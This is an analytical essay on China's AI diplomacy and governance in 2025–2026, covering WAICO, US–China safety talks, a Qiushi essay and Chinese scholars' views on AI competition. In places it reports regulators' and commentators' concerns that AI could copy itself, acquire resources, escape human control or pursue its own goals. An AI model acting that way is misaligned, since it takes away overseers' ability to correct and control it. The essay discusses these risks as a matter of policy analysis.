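Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes international AI cooperation and global AI governance.

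*China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. That makes 28, and China is presumably the 29th. The signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. On that count, the US did not sign, and it seems no EU member did either.

Xi opened the World AI Conference the next day, attending in person for the first time. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned of "new historical injustices" if developing countries were left out. He also asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a charge the Commerce Ministry regularly makes against US chip controls.

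Caixin Global lists his five-year pledges as 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI application centres with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. The training averages only 1,000 places a year for the entire developing world. The list does not include computing power, although Cambodia's prime minister asked at the conference for better access to it. China is short of AI chips itself, so it would find such a promise hard to keep.

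Since July, WAICO's most visible activity has been recruiting members. In September, Singapore was considering an invitation to join, according to a headline that ran with The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Singapore's answer will be informative because it is rich and has close ties to both Washington and Beijing. There is little public evidence so far that WAICO has started projects or written standards.

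### One main channel or two?

WAICO operates outside the UN system, which is in tension with China's support for the UN as the main channel for AI governance. In 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia and Brazil, adopted a declaration that rejected duplication in global AI governance and put the UN at its centre. A year later, all three countries signed up to WAICO, a new body.

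China says that WAICO supports the UN's work. Xinhua's commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) says WAICO's purpose is to help countries of the Global South develop and use AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave Beijing useful support by attending the signing and calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But he also said in the same speech that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", and WAICO so far includes only 29 countries.

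The two roles are compatible as long as WAICO mainly trains people and runs joint projects. They would conflict if WAICO started writing rules or technical standards for its members while the UN was trying to agree on worldwide ones. The founding agreement would allow this, because it makes global governance one of WAICO's tasks, alongside cooperation.

### Influence, access and a voice for developing countries

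Huang argued in 2023 that China was courting developing countries and defending its own access to technology while it was behind on the most advanced systems. The record since then largely supports this criticism. Xi made the complaint about national security and the offer of training places in the same speech, and countries that accept the offer may be more willing to back the complaint.

China's proposals can serve its own interests and still meet a real need. According to World Bank figures cited in a Chinese Communist Party essay of November 2026, a few developed countries account for 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the venture capital. If those figures class China as a developing country, as its own diplomacy does, other developing countries have an even smaller share. Yao fears that poorer countries will keep supplying data, buying products and following rules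 made by others. Huang accepts much of this. He thinks democracies should themselves offer developing countries a voice and safe access to AI, partly because the alternative is forums where China has too much leverage.

Yao also says cooperation should go beyond equipment purchases, access to platforms and short training courses, and should leave countries able to develop AI themselves without creating a new dependence. China may not meet this standard. Xi's 5,000 places look modest against it, and the Malaysian case is ambiguous because Yao presents it as a route to "sovereign" AI even though the chips and models come from China.

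### Growing concern about loss of control

Human control took up part of one clause in 2023. Chinese regulators have since become much more specific about how people might lose it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A safety framework issued under the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, in September 2024 did not rule out that future AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then said the aim was to guard against risks to human survival.

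The concern has also led to new institutions and rules. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

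Officials are less receptive when the warnings come from American companies. In September 2026, after Anthropic researchers had warned of human extinction, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Anthropic's proposal to slow down a Cold War tactic. State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for stronger AI security that month, but the dangers he named included advanced American models that could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports that he also saw an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power. A Chinese call to keep AI controllable may therefore refer to political control rather than to the danger that worries American safety researchers.

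### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest warning so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026), who writes under a pen name, first lists more familiar dangers, including deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict. Qing then says that, more alarmingly, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

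Qing writes that "individual countries", plainly meaning the US, have repeatedly imposed export controls on chips and formed small clubs that bypass the UN. In Qing's view, this has reduced trust between the major powers and held back cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

Qing's remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing wants better tools for detecting risks, flexible rules that respect national differences, and computing power and training for developing countries. Qing also calls for red lines that no one may cross, but does not specify them or ask anyone to slow down or limit model training. Qing considers broad agreement out of reach for now, and suggests that governments begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

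Starting with easy subjects is a reasonable way to build trust, but these projects would do little about AI that escapes human control. If the danger is as close as Qing suggests, work on the hard subjects has to begin at the same time. Qing also complains that global governance is fragmented, while praising WAICO and listing it alongside the UN as a platform for aligning rules and standards.

Readers disagree about how much the essay reveals, and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects their reactions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Another reading is that the essay expresses the journal's own view and does not signal a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", in the looser sense of a burst of progress.

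The translation matters less because Qing goes on to mention divergent goals and human survival directly. The commentary on the regulator's website had made the link to human survival a year earlier, so the November essay was new mainly in the standing of its outlet. Even there the line is not settled. In June *Qiushi*'s website had carried an essay from another Party journal, Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), which treats AI as a tool without a mind of its own and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. The November essay is good evidence that the Party now allows this fear a prominent place in its own press, but weak evidence of a new policy, because the proposals mostly repeat Xi's July speech.

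### The safety channel and the Shenzhen meeting

While Chinese officials were criticising American warnings, the two governments were negotiating about AI safety. Their teams discussed AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted new curbs at the White House on 24 September. They still agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

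ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's announcement, made within a day of the reported agreement, did not use it.

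US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

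Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) gives the Chinese account, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's remarks.

| | US account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status of the AI discussion | The leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" (Trump) | Xi said the two countries should coordinate more and prevent AI risks |
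| Human control | Humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI (Bessent) | AI should always remain under human control |
| Military use | The main point of the agreement | Not mentioned in the passage on AI |

The Chinese version is broader but commits China to less. In it, Xi urges both countries to keep AI under human control, whereas Bessent describes a specific agreement about military force. Xinhua does report one agreement from the meeting, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, which could include details on AI. The September dispute over terminology is a reason to treat Bessent's account with some caution until China confirms the military agreement.

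Bessent was also inconsistent about its scope. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then spoke only of "major" operations. The narrower version would not cover smaller strikes or individual drones, but it would still go further than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which concerned only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

A day before promising joint guardrails, Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI regulation because it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he accepts limits agreed with China but not limits set by an international body. That would leave little room for the UN-centred system China proposes, even though China is also negotiating the bilateral limits.

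The meeting also tests Qing's claim that export controls hold back safety cooperation. Washington had announced its remote-access rule three days earlier, and Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. Chip controls have evidently not stopped the two governments from talking, even about military AI. They may still limit how much the two sides will disclose, since exchanging test methods for advanced models requires more trust than agreeing that humans should stay in charge. Bessent said after the meeting that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

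## What Chinese scholars say about AI competition

Chinese scholars' views on AI competition vary more than official statements do, but scholars publish under censorship, and few would contradict a settled Party position in print. Some also advise the government. Gao Wen, for example, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, sits on the national advisory committee on AI strategy.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Chen Dingding of Jinan University made their conciliatory arguments in English, for foreign readers, while some of the bluntest statements about rivalry come from Chinese technical and military journals. Outsiders may therefore see a softer version of the debate. But moderate arguments also appear in publications for Chinese readers. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, for example, argued against "technological nationalism" in a Chinese magazine.

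### The case against the race framing

Xiao makes the fullest argument against the race framing in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xiao argues that supply chains, researchers and open-source projects still connect the United States and China, and that treating AI as a contest with one winner puts these links at risk. In Xiao's view, the framing also rewards speed, so each side shares less about safety and is more likely to miss dangers. Each side then begins to see the other's precautions as hostile, which reinforces the mistrust.

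Xiao adds that AI poses a danger of its own because a faulty system's behavior can look like a deliberate attack, and the system acts so fast that officials have little time to find out whether it is one. Two governments that expect the worst of each other could mistake a software failure for a cyberattack.

This last step is the most convincing because it holds whichever country is ahead. The point about links is weaker, since Washington and Beijing have each used the other's dependence on their chips or minerals as leverage. There is a little direct evidence on safety. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 complained about the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

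In *Divergence without divorce*, Chen and Chen (2025) appeal more to American self-interest. Chen Dingding is president of the Intellisia Institute, a think tank in Guangzhou, and Chen Yingfan is a research fellow there. They cite data showing that American researchers do their most influential AI work with Chinese partners, while China's most influential collaborations are with other countries, such as India, South Korea and Britain. So they argue that cutting ties would hurt the US more. They propose "selective safeguards" for sensitive areas such as military AI, and "managed interdependence" elsewhere.

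The citation data can't support all of this. Strong research groups may seek each other out, so collaboration may be more a sign of quality than a cause of it. Officials who want to keep computing power from the Chinese military would probably accept some loss of citations.

### Huang Ping's "from 1 to 10"

Huang Ping accepts that China and the US are competing but thinks China should compete differently. His September 2025 essay, translated in full in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, divides the competition into three stages. Until 2019, the US laid the technical foundations and Chinese companies applied them. From 2020 to 2023, the US led in general-purpose models while China pushed AI into particular industries. He argues that since DeepSeek-V2 appeared in 2024, the two countries have been in a "stalemate" within the same generation of technology, and that neither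 can pull clearly ahead in the near future.

Huang argues that in a long stalemate the advantage goes to whoever can make AI cheap, reliable and easy to use. Huang thinks China is weak at going "from 0 to 1", or inventing something new, but strong at going "from 1 to 10", or improving an invention and selling it widely. China has a complete range of industries, a huge market, and long practice in getting companies, universities and officials to work together. Huang therefore thinks China should aim at "not losing" rather than winning.

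Huang argues that China should not overinvest in basic research, because foreign governments can block machines but not scientific knowledge. He thinks the state should act mainly as a customer, opening hospitals, schools, transport and state-owned companies to AI products, and let the market choose the technology. He also opposes pursuing complete autonomy. Many foreign buyers already distrust anything labelled "Chinese AI", so he thinks China would lose more than the US if the world were divided by national labels.

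That puts Huang at odds with the official drive for self-reliance. He supports his caution with two years of field research in southern and eastern China, where scientists and companies rated Chinese technology well below its public reputation. His colleague Zheng Yongnian had reached a similar judgement in *The Middle-Technology Trap*, which places China at a medium level in its supply, industrial and value chains. Huang also takes from Zheng the call for China to open up even if other countries do not.

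Huang's plan depends on the stalemate lasting. A follower can keep up as long as new methods spread and leads fade. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a lead might grow instead, and the "0 to 1" work that Huang wants to limit would matter most. Although his goal is modest, he calls the competition a contest of national power that could determine the world's economic rules and even its dominant values.

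### Competing for military power

Hu Xiaofeng of the People's Liberation Army's National Defence University argued for urgency in 2016. He wrote that an army that falls behind in mechanisation can buy better equipment, and one that falls behind in information technology can catch up gradually, but one that falls behind in military AI may never catch up, because "war may not give you time". Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, argued a year later that the US was using AI to widen its lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Some Biden administration officials later reasoned about AGI in much the same way.

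Both men appear in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022. The researchers took every article with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title from China's largest academic database. They read all the articles, which total more than 800,000 characters, and used software to count words. Most of the articles' writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

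Ninety of the articles mentioned the US, naming it more often than all other countries combined. Interest was minimal until 2015. It rose sharply after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep the US lead through new technology, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The writers treated the US as both a rival and a model. They admired its programmes, copied its terms, and wrote more about narrowing the gap with the US than about overtaking it.

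The sample leans towards enthusiasts, because people who doubt the value of military AI seldom write articles about it. Two who did, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that adopting it hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The sample also includes only public articles, and it ends in 2022, before most of the chip controls and before Chinese models came close to American ones. Its emphasis on catching up may therefore be out of date.

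### Cooperation as a stag hunt

Xiao thinks cooperation is possible despite rivalry, and proposes keeping risk control separate from the competition over capabilities. Xiao suggests practical work among experts rather than a grand treaty. They would compare safety-testing methods, rehearse AI accidents, agree on terms and work out how to contact each other after an incident. The alert channel that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026 takes the same approach. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a 2024 meeting in Beijing where Chinese and foreign scientists had gone further. Their joint statement proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

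*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) uses game theory to explain why rivals might cooperate. Babic and Wong, who both teach at the University of Hong Kong, compare AI to a stag hunt. In this story from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The stag stands for avoiding dangerous mistakes and sharing the commercial gains from AI. Babic and Wong give no numbers, so the payoffs here are illustrative. The US payoff comes first in each pair.

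| US | China | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Cooperates | Goes alone | 0, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Goes alone | Cooperates | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Goes alone | Goes alone | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, each country does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make. If it expects the other to cooperate, cooperating is worth 4 and going alone is worth 3. If it expects the other to go alone, cooperating is worth 0 and going alone is still worth 3. Mutual cooperation and both going alone are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Which one results depends on trust. If the US thinks China will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* on average, so it is better than going alone only if *p* is above 75%.

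In this game, Xiao's small steps make sense because they reduce what a country loses if it cooperates and the other does not. If the country left cooperating alone got 2 instead of 0, the required level of trust would fall from 75% to 50%.

The prisoner's dilemma differs in one payoff. A country that goes alone while the other cooperates gets 5, more than the 4 it would get from mutual cooperation. Each country then does better by going alone whatever the other does, so both end up with 3. Trust doesn't solve this, because a country certain that the other will cooperate still gains most by going alone. The two would need inspections or penalties that change the payoffs, or a relationship long enough that cheating would lose a country more than it gains.

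The game that best describes AI competition depends on what a country gains by going ahead alone. Babic and Wong choose the stag hunt because one country's use of an AI model doesn't leave less of it for others. This is true of the software, but a military advantage for one side is a loss for the other. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, the prisoner's dilemma would fit better.

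Shared danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Suppose a country that goes alone has a probability *q* of losing control of its AI, which would give it a payoff of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. Going alone while the other country cooperates is then worth 5(1 − *q*). Once *q* passes 20%, that is less than the 4 it would get by cooperating too. Rivals could then cooperate out of self-interest, but only if both believed the danger was that large.

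### Reactions to the American calls for a slowdown

Chinese reactions in late 2026 suggest that this belief is not yet widely shared. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to slow down for safety. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

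Chinese analysts questioned the motives of American AI companies that called for a slowdown. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) noted that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares.

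The suspicion is understandable, given what Amodei asked for. But the analysts also described the opposite American position, rejecting any pause, as containment of China. If both slowing down and speeding up count as containment, no American policy could prove them wrong. Self-interest is also weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

Ma's prediction that no company would actually slow down has not held up well. At the end of November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had also slowed internal development. Six weeks is short, though, and Anthropic delayed partly to protect its models from theft.

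Two days later, senior Chinese scientists gave a more considered answer at a forum in Hong Kong. Faisal (2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account of the debate in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a national institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market, rather than a few company chiefs, to set the pace. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with technical progress.

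These positions are closer to Amodei's than the word "reject" suggests. Aviation authorities keep a new type of airliner out of service until it passes tests, much as Amodei wants a 60-to-90-day wait for new AI capabilities. Gao's exception could also cover self-improving AI, one of the main worries behind the American calls.

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and moderated the panel, questioned Gao's approach, warning that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. A rule that applies only to systems known to be dangerous would then come too late. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the forum omitted this exchange and focused on university cooperation and Hong Kong's role as a meeting place.

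### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race is mostly an American idea. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Elsewhere he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this and broadly agree. They see no sign of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and say China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first.

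Chinese policy mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the current five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, according to Transformer. One of his co-authors wrote that article, so it isn't independent support, but anyone can check the policy documents. Leading Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhu Songchun of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence think that true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, and that more computing power alone won't be enough.

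Chinese companies are harder to reconcile with his argument. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. The companies spend far less than their American rivals, but this is partly because they are short of money and chips.

Brandon Kirk Williams, then at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, argues the opposite in *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025). He contends that Xi is mobilising the Party, cities and companies to outpace America in AI. In June 2024 Xi told scientists to show a "new sense of urgency" on the "main battlefield of international competition". The Party's economic programme that year put emerging technologies first, and officials who deliver them can expect promotion. Local governments supplied two-thirds of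 China's public science and technology funding in 2022, and the city of Hefei alone runs twelve state-backed investment funds. Even Moutai, a liquor maker controlled by Guizhou province, has set up funds for semiconductors and biotechnology.

This is good evidence of a national effort to lead in technology but weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because the money also goes to robots, biotechnology and quantum computing, and Williams himself expects AI to become an ordinary technology like electricity. His argument and Ó hÉigeartaigh's can both be largely right. China is competing hard for technological and economic strength, in line with its official goals since 2017, but its government has shown little sign of betting on one decisive breakthrough. Hu Xiaofeng's 2016 article shows that not all AI competition is an American invention.

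Rendall and colleagues warn that China may still feel compelled to join such a race because Americans say it already has. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* describes a similar earlier case. In 2016 the White House published two papers on AI strategy, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that the US was making AI a national priority. The State Council's plan of July 2017 resembled those papers in aims and detail, and it in turn alarmed the Americans. The sequence shows how easily each side can take the other's ambitions as a reason for its own, though it doesn't prove that the American papers caused the Chinese plan, since some Chinese AI programmes are older.

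In 2026, Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese state to gather the country's scarce AI chips into one programme. Such an effort would be the clearest sign that China is racing to AGI.
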